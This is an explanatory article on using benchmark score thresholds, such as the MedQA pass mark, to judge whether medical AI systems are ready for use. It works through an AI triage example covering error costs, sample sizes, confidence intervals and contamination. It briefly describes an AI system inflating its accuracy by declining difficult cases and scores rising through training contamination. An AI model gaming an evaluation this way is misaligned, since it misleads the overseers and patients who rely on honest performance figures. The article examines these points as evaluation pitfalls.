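# Using benchmark score thresholds to decide whether AI systems are ready for high-stakes use

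## How a test score becomes a deployment decision

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, and researchers use benchmarks mainly to compare AI systems with one another. A threshold is a chosen score on the test, such as 60% of the questions correct. A score gate is a rule that permits deployment only if the system's score reaches the threshold. Licensing exams for doctors and lawyers apply a similar rule to people. People disagree about how far organisations can rely on a score gate when the use is high-stakes, meaning that errors can cause someone to lose their health, their liberty or a great deal of money.

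Much of the recent argument concerns large language models (LLMs), AI models that learn from text to answer questions and carry on conversations. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) observes that benchmarks dominate the evaluation of health care LLMs before clinical use, and that developers cite high scores as early evidence of readiness.

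Approving a system makes sense only for an intended use, which states the task, the users, the patients or clients, and the setting. "Medical question answering" is too vague, but "suggesting an urgency level to triage nurses for adults who arrive at this hospital's emergency department" is specific enough for an evaluator to check the test against it.

A gate can combine several thresholds. In 2022 and 2023, the Korean medical licensing examination required at least 40% in each session and 60% overall. Without the session minimum, a candidate could make up for a serious weakness in one part of the exam with strength in another. *KorMedMCQA-V* (2026), a benchmark for models that read images as well as text, applied the same rule to AI models. All five proprietary models passed in both years. MedGemma 4B, a small medical model from Google, failed the 2022 exam with 36.1% on the combined second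 to fourth sessions.

### What the score counts

Medical question sets usually yield one number, accuracy, which is the share of items that the system gets right. For a system that raises alarms, accuracy is a poor guide on its own, and evaluators use four other quantities:

- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system catches.
- Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears.
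- Prevalence is the share of people who have the condition in the first place.
- Positive predictive value is the share of the system's alarms that are true cases.

A hypothetical system flags possible sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its developers test it on 1,000 patients, half of whom have sepsis. A hospital then uses it on a ward where 20 in 1,000 patients have sepsis.

| | Test set (50% have sepsis) | Ward (2% have sepsis) |
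|---|---|---|
| True cases flagged | 450 | 18 |
| True cases missed | 50 | 2 |
| Non-cases flagged | 50 | 98 |
| Non-cases cleared | 450 | 882 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Positive predictive value | 90% | 16% |

The system performs identically in both columns, and a gate at 85% accuracy would let it through on either. Yet on the ward 98 of its 116 alarms are false, and nurses who respond to every one of them will waste about five trips in six. The arithmetic is general:

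positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

When prevalence is low, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Accuracy can also mislead in the other direction, since a program that never raised an alarm would be 98% accurate on this ward but miss all twenty patients. An alarm system therefore needs separate thresholds for sensitivity and specificity, and a buyer needs to know the prevalence at its own site to understand what those thresholds will mean in practice.

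### How 60% became the mark to beat

The best-known threshold in medical AI comes from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which candidates for a US medical licence take in three parts called Steps. According to USMLE's *Scores & Transcripts* page, examinees typically must answer about 60% of the multiple-choice items correctly to pass, but the exact share varies by Step and by form of the exam. The official standard is a level of proficiency, which the programme reviews from time to time, and 60% is only a rough equivalent.

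The 60% figure entered AI research through MedQA, a benchmark of licensing-exam questions whose US test set has 1,273 items with four options each. A typical item describes a patient in just over a hundred words. In one, a nine-year-old boy with leukaemia develops a fever after chemotherapy, and the candidate must pick the factor that most strongly indicates a poor prognosis (the answer is his cytogenetics, the chromosomal abnormality in his cancer). *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (Liévin, Hother and colleagues, 2022) includes that item and compares the models' scores with two human reference points, 60% for a pass and 87% for an expert. The 60% mark was a convenient round number and remained in use, but it corresponds to no actual pass mark because MedQA pools questions from all the Steps.

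Models at first scored far below the passing score. *AgentClinic* (2024), a benchmark of simulated consultations, gives the score in September 2021 as 38.1%. In December 2022, Liévin and colleagues got Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, to 60.2%. They sampled 100 worked answers to every question and took the most common choice, which put Codex above the passing score by two or three questions. Google's Med-PaLM reached 67.2% in the same month. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) called Med-PaLM the first model to exceed a passing score, though Codex arguably shares that distinction. Singhal, Tu and colleagues' own Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% in May 2023, and by November the best result was 90.2%, above the expert mark.

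Every model tested in two 2026 studies scored above the pass mark. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) reports MedQA scores for fourteen models, ranging from 67.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, to 94.7%. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) reports October 2026 tests of 28 configurations, meaning models with particular settings. They scored between 67.7% and 96.9%, and eleven scored above 94%.

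Raising the threshold does not help much, because the top models have nearly the same scores. The top two in that test, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, differed by one question out of 1,273. The same is happening with specialist exams. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), two GPT-6 models came so close to a perfect score on specialty-training questions that the set no longer separates frontier models.

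The pass mark is still used even though it no longer distinguishes between models, partly because score thresholds are so convenient. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) notes that benchmarks are standardised, reproducible and inexpensive, that they give immediate results, and that regulators want consistent metrics. Clinicians and administrators also sat such exams themselves or know people who did, so "passing USMLE" means something to them straight away. At the prices Freyer and colleagues recorded, running their best-scoring model through all of MedQA costs a little over a dollar, whereas a clinical trial takes months or years and many staff.

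Fairness is a better argument for gates than low cost. If a hospital sets the passing score before anyone has seen results, neither the vendor nor an enthusiastic head of department can later pick the measure on which a favourite product does best. Competing vendors also face the same test, and the loser can see why it lost. Case-by-case expert judgement gives weaker protection on both counts. These are good reasons to have a gate somewhere in the process, whether or not the test has much to do with the work.

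### The chain from score to patient

A hospital that admits a system on its score is making an inference, usually without writing it down. The inference has four links:

1. **The test items represent the task.** To check this, evaluators collect real requests or records from the intended setting and compare them with the test items, or score the system on them directly.
2. **The score reflects ability.** The system must be getting answers right because it can do what the items require, and not because it met the questions in training or exploits their format. Retests with new questions, changed wording or no answer choices bear on this.
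3. **The ability holds up with the intended users and at the site.** The evidence here comes from user studies, in which intended users work with the system and researchers score the joint result, and from silent trials, in which the system runs on live cases while those giving care cannot see its output.
4. **Better decisions lead to better outcomes.** Only studies that measure what happens to patients can test this, ideally with random assignment.

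Studies that correlate exam scores with performance in the real task cut across several links at once.

A system can do well on a test and poorly at the task the test is meant to represent, even when it is given all the relevant information. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (Yang, Vrettos and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that return a probability for each option instead of writing out an answer. On MedQA, the best model had an AUROC of 0.99. AUROC measures how well a system ranks right answers above wrong ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On emergency triage, the best model assigned the correct urgency level in 56% of cases, compared with 85% for triage nurses.

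The two measures differ, so subtracting one from the other is not valid. It is also a fair objection that these models answer without intermediate reasoning. Related models that write text did better, but by only 3 to 5 percentage points of balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the answer classes) across 32 tasks. If triage were typical of those tasks, most of the gap with the nurses would remain. There is less evidence of this sort than there should be. Yang and colleagues cite a review of 519 studies of LLMs in health care, of which 44.5% tested medical knowledge and 5% used real patient-care data.

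A better benchmark could repair only part of the chain from test score to deployment decision. Raman and colleagues sort the assumptions behind a benchmark by the data needed to test them. Task assumptions are about how closely test conversations match real ones, and a sample of real conversations is enough to check them. Outcome assumptions are about what people do with the answers and what happens as a result. No benchmark contains that information, however carefully its designers write the questions.

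In Bean and colleagues' randomised trial, members of the public used LLMs to work out what was wrong with a patient. A reanalysis separated the loss in accuracy due to task assumptions from the loss due to outcome assumptions. Given a complete, doctor-written description in a single message, the models named the condition 95% of the time. This fell to 83% with single messages written by patients, and to 64% with back-and-forth conversation. The participants, with the LLM's help, named the condition 34% of the time. By this reckoning, task assumptions account for 31 points of the loss and outcome assumptions for the other 30.

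The second figure is somewhat uncertain because it is what remained after subtracting the effect of the task assumptions, and it therefore includes any factor missed in the reanalysis. The split between patients' wording and conversation also depends on which the analyst changes first, and all of these results come from one trial. Still, unless the error is very large, rewriting the benchmark would have removed only about half of the gap.

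### Ruling out and ruling in

An organisation can use a threshold to reject a system that scores too low or to approve one that scores high enough. People switch between these uses without noticing, but approval requires more evidence. A system is ready only if all four links hold, so showing that one is broken is enough to reject it. A passing score is not enough to approve it, because it provides no evidence about the links the test did not examine.

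A score threshold can be treated as a diagnostic test for readiness, with a positive predictive value equal to the share of passing systems that are fit for the intended use. Suppose that 20 of 100 candidate systems are fit, and that the exam is easy enough for all 20 to pass, along with 76 of the 80 unfit ones. The exam correctly rules out the four systems that fail. Of the 96 that pass, 20 are fit, which is 21%, compared with 20% before the exam, so a pass gives the hospital almost no evidence that a system is fit.

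These numbers are made up, but a test that all fourteen models and all 28 configurations pass has much the same problem. Raising the pass mark would help only if unfit systems then failed more often than fit ones. A stricter pharmacology exam will not identify a system that is unfit because nurses misread its advice.

Rejecting a system for a low score also requires certain conditions, though they are less demanding than those for accepting one. The test must measure something the task needs. A program that transcribes consultations could fail a licensing exam and still transcribe well. The low score must also reflect the system itself rather than how someone ran it. In tests by Freyer and colleagues, the model Kimi K2.5 scored 94.5% with its reasoning switched on and 85.0% with it off, so it would have passed a 90% threshold in only one of the two settings. Another model, GLM-5, scored 89.7%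 when failed responses counted as wrong and 95.0% when the researchers allowed retries. A hospital might well reject a system that so often fails to respond, but it should know that the reason is unreliability and not poor medical knowledge.

The two kinds of error also have different consequences. Wrongly rejecting a good system causes some delay while the developer fixes the fault and resubmits it. Wrongly approving a bad one exposes patients to it, possibly for a long time, because staff who believe it has passed its exam have less reason to look for problems. Human licensing guards against this by also requiring doctors to complete medical school and years of supervised practice. A hospital that applies the same pass mark to an AI system does not get those additional safeguards.

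Raman and colleagues therefore place the benchmark at the start of a staged evaluation. If the system scores poorly, the evaluation can end there, at little expense. If it scores well, evaluators test it on real queries from the intended setting, then use behavioural studies or a randomised trial to test the assumptions about outcomes that matter most and lack evidence.

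## Setting the pass mark and the number of test cases

The first stage of such an evaluation needs a pass mark, and one borrowed from a licensing exam has no connection with the harm that a system's errors would do. In *Targeted test evaluation*, Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues (2019) describe a better way to set one, developed for medical tests. They start from the test's place in patients' care and the share of patients who have the condition. They then work out the consequences of each kind of error, and use these to set the lowest sensitivity and specificity that would justify using the test. They calculate how many patients the study needs only after setting these minimums. Researchers often skip these steps. In a review of 126 diagnostic accuracy studies that Korevaar and colleagues cite, only 12% tested a hypothesis related to the study's aims and at most 11% justified their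 sample size.

The method also applies to AI systems that sort cases. Suppose a regional health service runs an out-of-hours line where patients type in their symptoms. The line receives 100,000 contacts a year, of which 2,000 (2%) are true emergencies. Nurses now read the messages and decide which cases are urgent, and the service is considering an AI triage assistant for that job.

### What each error costs

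The service first writes down the intended use. The assistant will read messages from adults and flag those who need to go to an emergency department immediately. A nurse will phone every flagged patient within ten minutes, and everyone else will join the ordinary queue, where the wait can be several hours.

That statement already determines how serious each kind of error is. A miss leaves someone with a heart attack in the queue, while a false alarm takes ten minutes of a nurse's time and frightens the patient. If the assistant sent ambulances itself, false alarms would do far more harm, and if a nurse also read every unflagged message within 15 minutes, misses would do less. The same software can therefore need different pass marks in two hospitals. Korevaar and colleagues give the example of a test for ruling out disease that has a sensitivity of 99.9% but a specificity of only 30%. It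 could still be useful, because it spares 30% of healthy people further tests and misses one sick person in a thousand.

Percentages hide how much is at stake, so the service converts them into patients per year:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Emergencies missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 400 | 19,600 | 8% |
| 95% | 90% | 100 | 9,800 | 16% |
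| 99% | 90% | 20 | 9,800 | 17% |
| 95% | 99% | 100 | 980 | 66% |

Raising sensitivity from 95% to 99% prevents 80 missed cases a year. Reducing the nurses' false alarms requires higher specificity instead.

### Whom the assistant has to beat

No triage catches everything, so the service needs a comparator to judge the assistant against. The obvious one is current care, but people often overestimate how good that is, and the estimate also depends on which humans one measures.

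*Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) covers 98,946 calls to NHS 111, England's urgent care telephone line. Call operators without medical training assessed callers first, and clinicians, usually nurses, then phoned back to reassess them. Both used decision software. Among patients who went to an emergency department within the next 24 hours, the operators had rated 93.5% as needing care within six hours, and the clinicians 80.4%. An AI system with 88% sensitivity on this measure would do worse than the operators but better than the clinicians.

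The operators' advantage came with more false alarms, however. They rated 70,428 of the calls as needing care within two hours, and 21% of those patients went to an emergency department. The clinicians gave that rating to 19,984 calls, and 46% of those patients went. The same AI system might well do better than the operators on false alarms but worse than the clinicians. *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage* found a similar trade-off between professions. Its assessors judged that nurses had seriously underestimated the urgency of 3.7% of calls and general practitioners 7.3%, but the nurses were about twice as likely as the general practitioners to overestimate it.

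These measures are imperfect. Emergency department visits show what patients did, partly on the advice of the triage itself, rather than what they needed. The English figures also leave out callers whom the operators sent straight to emergency care. Averages hide differences between clinicians too. Sexton and colleagues found that the odds of underestimating the urgency of a patient who later entered hospital varied about sixteenfold across the middle 95% of clinicians. A service's verdict on the assistant can therefore depend on whether it compares the assistant with its best nurse or with whichever nurse is on duty.

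The comparator should handle the same cases as the system. If the nurses' figure comes from last winter's cases and the assistant's from a set of tidy written ones, the difference may only reflect how hard the cases were. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, advises using the same cases in its draft guidance of January 2025, and allows the comparator to be a clinician, another validated device or the standard of care.

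Suppose the service runs such a check and finds that its nurses catch 93% of emergencies and correctly clear 93% of the other contacts. At that rate, they miss 140 emergencies a year.

### From tolerable errors to a threshold

The service can now set limits on misses and false alarms. A panel of clinicians and patients decides that the upheaval is worthwhile only if misses fall from 140 to 100 or fewer. With 2,000 emergencies, that means a sensitivity of at least 95%. The nurses can make about 32 urgent calls a day, or 11,700 a year. At 95% sensitivity, 1,900 of those calls will go to real emergencies. That leaves room for 9,800 false alarms among 98,000 other contacts, so specificity must be at least 90%.

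Korevaar and colleagues give a real example of this kind of derivation, for rules that identify which children with a sore throat have a bacterial infection. About 35 in 100 do, but doctors were prescribing antibiotics to 60 or more. The researchers wanted at most 40 prescriptions per 100 children. A rule with 85% sensitivity would lead to about 30 prescriptions for infected children, so at most 10 of the 65 others could receive antibiotics, which requires a specificity of about 85%.

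A screening programme can likewise start from the number of missed cases it would tolerate each year. Vardanega, Bobrowska and colleagues (2026) did so in *Minimally acceptable criteria and required sample size for an accuracy study* for a prenatal blood test for sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder. In England, the test would replace testing the father. The experts they consulted would tolerate at most nine missed cases a year and preferred no more than two, which led to minimum sensitivities of 96% and 99% respectively. The experts also wanted at least a quarter of positive results to be correct, because a couple who both carry the gene have a one in four chance of having an affected child. This required a specificity of about 88%.

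Developers often choose a pass mark first and justify it afterwards. *Definitive Guide to AI/ML SaMD Acceptance Criteria* (Shrestha, 2025) advises companies to start with a reasonable guess, such as 80% for both sensitivity and specificity, and then look for evidence to support it. The guide's data suggest that 80% is also the median sensitivity mark in the public summaries of AI devices that the FDA has allowed onto the market. The guide comes from a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, and its figures are approximate because an LLM extracted most of the data. An 80% sensitivity mark may be reasonable for software that only decides the order in which a radiologist reads a set of scans, since the radiologist will read all of them. On the triage line, it would mean 400 missed emergencies a year, nearly three times as many as the nurses miss.

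### What 95% on 1,000 items can conceal

Suppose that the vendor reports that the assistant judged 95% of 1,000 randomly chosen messages correctly. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 1,000) = 0.0135,

or about 1.35 percentage points either way. The result looks precise. But at a prevalence of 2%, the 1,000 messages hold only about 20 emergencies. The assistant might have caught 19 of them, or it might have caught ten and done slightly better on the other 980. The headline would be 95% in both cases.

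Even a score of 19 out of 20 is weak evidence. The exact 95% confidence interval, a range calculated to contain the true value at least 95% of the time, runs from about 75% to nearly 100%. For the service, that means between a few and almost 500 missed emergencies a year.

The simple formula does not work on samples this small. For 19 out of 20, it gives an upper limit of 105%, and for 20 out of 20 it gives a margin of zero, as if the assistant could never fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova tested such formulas on simulated benchmarks whose true accuracy they knew (*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, 2025). With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and smaller sets did worse. They recommend the Wilson interval, which gives 76% to 99% for 19 out of 20, or a simple Bayesian one. They consider the exact interval valid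 but wider than necessary. They also warn that each subtask needs its own interval, based on its own number of questions rather than the whole benchmark's, which matters here because emergencies are in effect a subtask.

A test with many responses can also include few emergencies. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) collected 960 responses from OpenAI's consumer health service soon after its launch in January 2026. They wrote 60 patient descriptions and presented each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. Only four of the descriptions were clear emergencies, drawn from two clinical scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood).

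ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency in 33 of the 64 emergency responses (52%), and 28 of those errors came from the asthma case. It made no such error in 128 responses to a further set of four textbook emergencies, such as stroke and anaphylaxis. Pooling both sets would give a miss rate of 17%, so the rate depends on which diseases are counted. The study is good evidence that ChatGPT Health could fail badly on a worsening asthma attack, but any estimate from it of how many emergencies the service would miss in real use rests on six clinical situations, however many times the researchers presented each one.

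### How many emergencies are enough

A system should pass only if the lower end of its confidence interval is above the mark. If the observed score alone had to reach 95%, an assistant whose true sensitivity was slightly below 95% would pass almost half the time. The FDA's draft calls inference from such point estimates "not generally acceptable" in the primary analysis. It recommends two-sided 95% intervals, which leave a 2.5% chance that a system exactly at the mark will pass by luck. Sensitivity and specificity should each have an interval that lies entirely above their own mark.

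If a system makes no errors in *n* independent test cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* of roughly 3/*n*. An assistant that catches all 300 emergencies in a test may still miss up to about 1% of emergencies in use, which is 20 patients a year on the triage line. Drug safety researchers use the same rule to plan studies. In *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, finding no liver problems in 1,250 patients would have put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000.

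The rule of three gives the upper limit on the miss rate at a one-sided confidence of 95%. Under the stricter 2.5% standard (97.5% confidence), a system must catch every emergency in a test of at least 368 to rule out a miss rate of 1%.

Most systems will miss some cases, and the service then needs a fuller calculation. The number of emergencies required is

*n* = [1.96 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 1.28 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

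where *p*₀ is the mark and *p*₁ is the sensitivity that the developers expect. The 1.96 holds the chance of a lucky pass at 2.5%. The 1.28 gives a system that really is as good as its developers expect a 90% chance of passing. For a mark of 95%, the results are:

| True sensitivity | Emergencies needed | Random contacts needed to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 193 | 9,650 |
| 98% | 409 | 20,450 |
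| 97% | 1,043 | 52,150 |
| 96% | 4,601 | 230,050 |

The assistant passes if it misses at most 11 of the 409 emergencies, which is an observed sensitivity of at least 97.3%. The table also shows that the number of emergencies needed rises quickly as the assistant's true sensitivity approaches the pass mark. To show that an assistant with a true sensitivity of 96% exceeds 95%, the service would need every emergency from more than two years.

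Vardanega and colleagues faced this problem with the sickle cell test. If its true sensitivity were 99.5%, showing that it exceeded 99% would take 2,582 affected pregnancies, even though they accepted a 5% chance of the test passing by luck. Finding that many would require testing 65,509 women known from a blood test to be carriers, and England has about 6,200 such women a year. Vardanega and colleagues suggest pooled studies, designs that need fewer tests, and a stepwise approach in which routine use supplies accuracy data over time.

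The triage service can gather enough test cases more easily because it keeps records. It can take emergencies from the past year and add a random sample of other contacts. About 2,200 of these other contacts would be enough to show a specificity above 90% if the true figure is 92%. The service must then calculate the share of alarms that are true using the real 2% prevalence, not the prevalence in the enriched sample. It also has to find the emergencies that its nurses missed, for instance by matching its contacts with hospital admissions, because otherwise the test will leave out the hardest cases.

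### Separate marks for severe errors and for subgroups

A single sensitivity mark treats all misses alike, although telling a patient with a suspected stroke to rest at home is worse than offering a same-day appointment. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) put 150 questions about breathing problems to three LLMs in July 2026 and counted severe errors separately. The best, ChatGPT-5.5, gave a clinically acceptable first answer to 88.0% of the questions and made major safety errors in 3.3%. It recommended too little urgency in four of the 50 questions that called for emergency care. That is 8%, with a Wilson interval from 3% to 19%, so 50 emergencies leave the true rate very uncertain. The 88% does not describe any real stream of patients either, because the set has equal numbers of low-,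 moderate- and high-risk questions.

Where an error is intolerable, a separate limit on how often it happens is safer than a score that weights errors by severity. *A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) divides 30 measures into a "safety gate" and an "effectiveness gate" and weights each measure from 1 to 5, with 5 for errors that could kill the patient immediately. Six models scored 13.3% lower in high-risk scenarios, which an unstratified average would have hidden. (The top-scoring model came from the lead author's company.) But the measures in each gate still feed into a weighted average, so a system can offset a fatal drug interaction with good marks elsewhere.

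Such a limit also needs a set number of test cases. "No missed strokes" is an easy requirement if the test contains five strokes. With 300, it is meaningful but strict. A system that misses one stroke in 200 on average would pass only 22% of the time. The service might do better to allow one or two misses in a larger set.

Emergencies are also scarce within subgroups. If people over 75 account for 15% of emergencies, a test with 409 emergencies includes about 61 from that group. Even if the assistant catches all 61, the rule of three implies that its miss rate for the group could still be almost 5%. Human triage can also be less safe for some groups. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* cites a review in which out-of-hours telephone triage was safe for 97% of all patients, but for only 46% when researchers examined high-risk groups.

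The FDA's draft recommends analysing results by factors including sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity and site. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant difference between Black and white patients in how often ChatGPT Health underestimated urgency. But their data were compatible with anything from 8 points in favour of Black patients to 14 points against them, so the result cannot show that the system treats both groups equally.

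Requiring a full statistical pass in every subgroup can also fail a good system. If the system has a 90% chance of passing in each of ten independent subgroups, it has only a 35% chance of passing in all ten. A sensible compromise is to collect extra cases from the few groups where there is a specific reason for concern and hold the assistant to the full pass mark there. For the other groups, the service can set a lower pass mark that would catch a gross failure.

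### When "no worse" is good enough

Sometimes a service does not need the assistant to be better than its nurses. If the assistant answers in seconds or frees the nurses for other work, it is enough that patients are not appreciably worse off. The service can check this with a non-inferiority test. It chooses a margin, the largest loss of sensitivity it would accept, and the assistant passes if the confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity between the assistant and the nurses excludes a loss that large.

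The panel should convert the margin into numbers of patients, as with the pass mark. On the triage line, a margin of two percentage points would allow up to 40 additional missed emergencies a year, and five points would allow up to 100. A narrower margin requires more test cases. Suppose the nurses and the assistant each miss 7% of emergencies, and 3% of emergencies are missed by both. They then disagree on 8% of emergencies. If both assess the same cases, testing a margin of two points takes about 2,100 emergencies, and testing a margin of five points takes about 340. There will be pressure to choose the wider margin because it makes the study cheaper, so the panel should settle on a margin before anyone works out what the study will cost.

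### Weighing misses against false alarms

Two separate marks cannot rank a system that misses fewer emergencies but raises more false alarms. Net benefit is a way to do so. The panel states how many false alarms it would accept in order to catch one more emergency, and the calculation subtracts the false alarms at that rate of exchange:

net benefit = emergencies caught − (false alarms ÷ accepted false alarms per emergency)

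Statisticians usually divide the result by the number of patients and express the exchange rate as a probability. Someone who accepts 50 false alarms per emergency would act on any risk above 1 in 51, or about 2%. Plotting net benefit over a range of such probabilities is called decision curve analysis. The FDA's draft lists it among the methods for systems that produce a risk score. *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices* (Chen, Lu and Simonetti, 2023) also suggests it for judging clinical usefulness.

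In the table, assistant A only just meets both of the service's pass marks. Assistant B is a more cautious version, with a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 80%.

| | Emergencies caught | False alarms | Net benefit at 50 false alarms per emergency | Net benefit at 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present nurses | 1,860 | 6,860 | 1,723 | 1,826 |
| Assistant A | 1,900 | 9,800 | 1,704 | 1,851 |
| Assistant B | 1,980 | 19,600 | 1,588 | 1,882 |
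| Flag everyone | 2,000 | 98,000 | 40 | 1,510 |

If missing one emergency is considered as bad as 50 false alarms, the nurses do better than assistant A, even though A meets both pass marks. A catches 40 more emergencies than the nurses but raises 2,940 more false alarms, or about 74 for each extra emergency caught. If missing one emergency is considered as bad as 200 false alarms, both assistants do better than the nurses and B does best, although B fails the specificity mark and would require twice as many calls as the nurses can make.

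The data can't determine the right exchange rate, and panel members may disagree about it by a factor of four. But they already make this trade when they choose two pass marks, and with net benefit they can see which disagreements affect the verdict. Wang and colleagues' weights, by comparison, run only from 1 to 5. This simple form of net benefit counts every miss as equally bad, so it supplements the limits on severe errors but does not replace them.

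### Fixing the plan and counting the attempts

The service should write down all of these choices before it tests anything. The FDA's draft recommends this for the protocol, acceptance criteria, sample size and analysis, and advises developers not to adjust the model in response to the test results. Chen and colleagues, who are FDA statisticians, also recommend that developers lock the algorithm before anyone collects or unseals the test data. For an LLM, that means recording the model version, prompt and settings. Xiao and colleagues fixed their questions, reference answers and analysis plan in advance, but because they used the public web versions, they could not check exactly which model each name referred to.

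The plan also needs a rule for cases the system declines to assess. Suppose the assistant says it cannot judge the message in 20 of the 409 emergencies, and misses 8 of the other 389. Its sensitivity is 97.9% if the service ignores the refusals and 93.2% if it counts them as misses. Only the first figure passes. The right rule depends on where those patients go next, which the intended use should already specify. The FDA's draft describes the same problem in skin cameras, where a device can appear more accurate by rejecting difficult images as poor quality.

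Then there is the number of attempts. A system exactly at the mark has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. If its developer can try ten times with fresh cases each time, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − 0.975¹⁰ = 0.22,

or about 22%. The same arithmetic applies to a hospital that tests ten such products from different vendors and buys whichever passes. Reusing the same cases is no remedy, because developers learn from each failure which answers to fix.

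In its draft, the FDA asks for a justification of any repeated test. A service can go further by limiting the number of attempts, requiring new cases for each and counting a vendor's unpublished failures. It can also divide the 2.5% among the attempts it allows. With ten attempts, each would get 0.25%, and testing an assistant whose true sensitivity is 98% would require 696 emergencies instead of 409.

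### When the mark is too high

Each of these safeguards makes it harder for a bad system to pass, and most make it harder for a good one too. Wrongly refusing a system delays its developer, and when present care is poor, it also harms patients. Suppose the assistant's true sensitivity is 96%, so it would miss 80 emergencies a year where the nurses miss 140. If a cautious board insists on 99%, it will almost certainly refuse the assistant, and 60 more patients a year will wait in the wrong queue. This error is easy to overlook because the service is used to misses by the nurses, so nobody will record them as a result of the board's decision.

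The panel's own mark of 95% is almost as hard to pass. With 409 emergencies, this assistant would fail about nine times in ten because the test is too small to distinguish 96% from 95%. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need about 630 emergencies if the test were whether it beats the nurses' 93%, and 4,601 if the test were whether it beats 95%. The false alarms and disruption may justify demanding a clear improvement on present care, but the panel should know how many more emergencies the extra two points require.

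Korevaar and colleagues caution against treating a failed test as proof that the product is useless. The study may have been too small, the mark too strict, or the product better suited to another role. In their sore throat example, one prediction rule scored above 85% on both measures, but its confidence intervals extended below the mark. They rightly did not approve it and added that a larger sample might change the result.

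A gate can allow for this by having three outcomes. The service accepts the assistant if the whole interval lies above the mark and refuses it if the whole interval lies below. If the interval straddles the mark, the service collects more cases, under a plan written in advance that accounts for the second look. Regulators are considering a more lenient version. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reports that the FDA asked in August 2026 whether it should accept more uncertainty before these devices reach the market and rely more on monitoring afterwards. For the triage line, that would mean letting the assistant work alongside the nurses while the service collects the emergency cases it still needs, which is defensible only if someone is counting the emergencies the assistant misses.

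## Checking that the score reflects ability

A confidence interval accounts only for the error that comes from which cases happened to be included in the test. It is a guide to ability only if a correct answer shows that the system can do the task and a wrong answer shows that it cannot. If the system saw the questions during training, or if the answer key is wrong, adding more cases makes the score more precise but does not correct these problems.

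### Questions the system has already seen

The internet text that developers use to train LLMs can include published test questions and their answers. Researchers call this contamination. A contaminated model's score partly reflects memory, and outsiders usually cannot tell how much because they cannot inspect the training data.

Benchmark designers seldom guard against contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) rated 56 medical benchmarks against a checklist, using an LLM for the first ratings and three researchers to correct them. They judged that 49 of the 56 (88%) failed to address contamination. Designers could at least add a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers find the test file and leave it out of training, or use only questions written after a model's training data ends.

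A hospital can look for contamination by comparing scores on public questions with scores on private ones of similar difficulty. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) presents a triage benchmark that allows this. Its final test has 135 public items and 134 that researchers can get only by agreeing not to share them, with almost the same mix of correct answers in each half. A system that does much better on the public half was probably trained on it. But the halves are small enough that, at 60% accuracy, a gap of less than about 12 percentage points could be chance.

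Another option is to keep replacing the questions. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that researchers can regenerate, though somebody has to check a new answer key each time.

### Errors in the answer key

Answer keys need checking even when the questions are old, because a key may be wrong from the start or go out of date when treatment guidelines change. Chen, Yu and colleagues found no clear data audit or expert review in 31 of the 56 benchmarks they examined.

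Errors in the answer key matter most when a benchmark is saturated (the best systems all score close to the maximum). Suppose that 3% of MedQA's keyed answers were wrong. A system with perfect medical knowledge would then score 97%, almost exactly what the best configuration scored in Freyer and colleagues' tests. The one-question difference between the top two models would not show which was better. A system could score well above 97% only by reproducing the wrong answers, which would suggest contamination.

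Clinicians can audit an answer key by answering a random sample of the questions without seeing the key. Checking only the questions the system was marked wrong on is quicker but biased, because corrections can then only raise the score.

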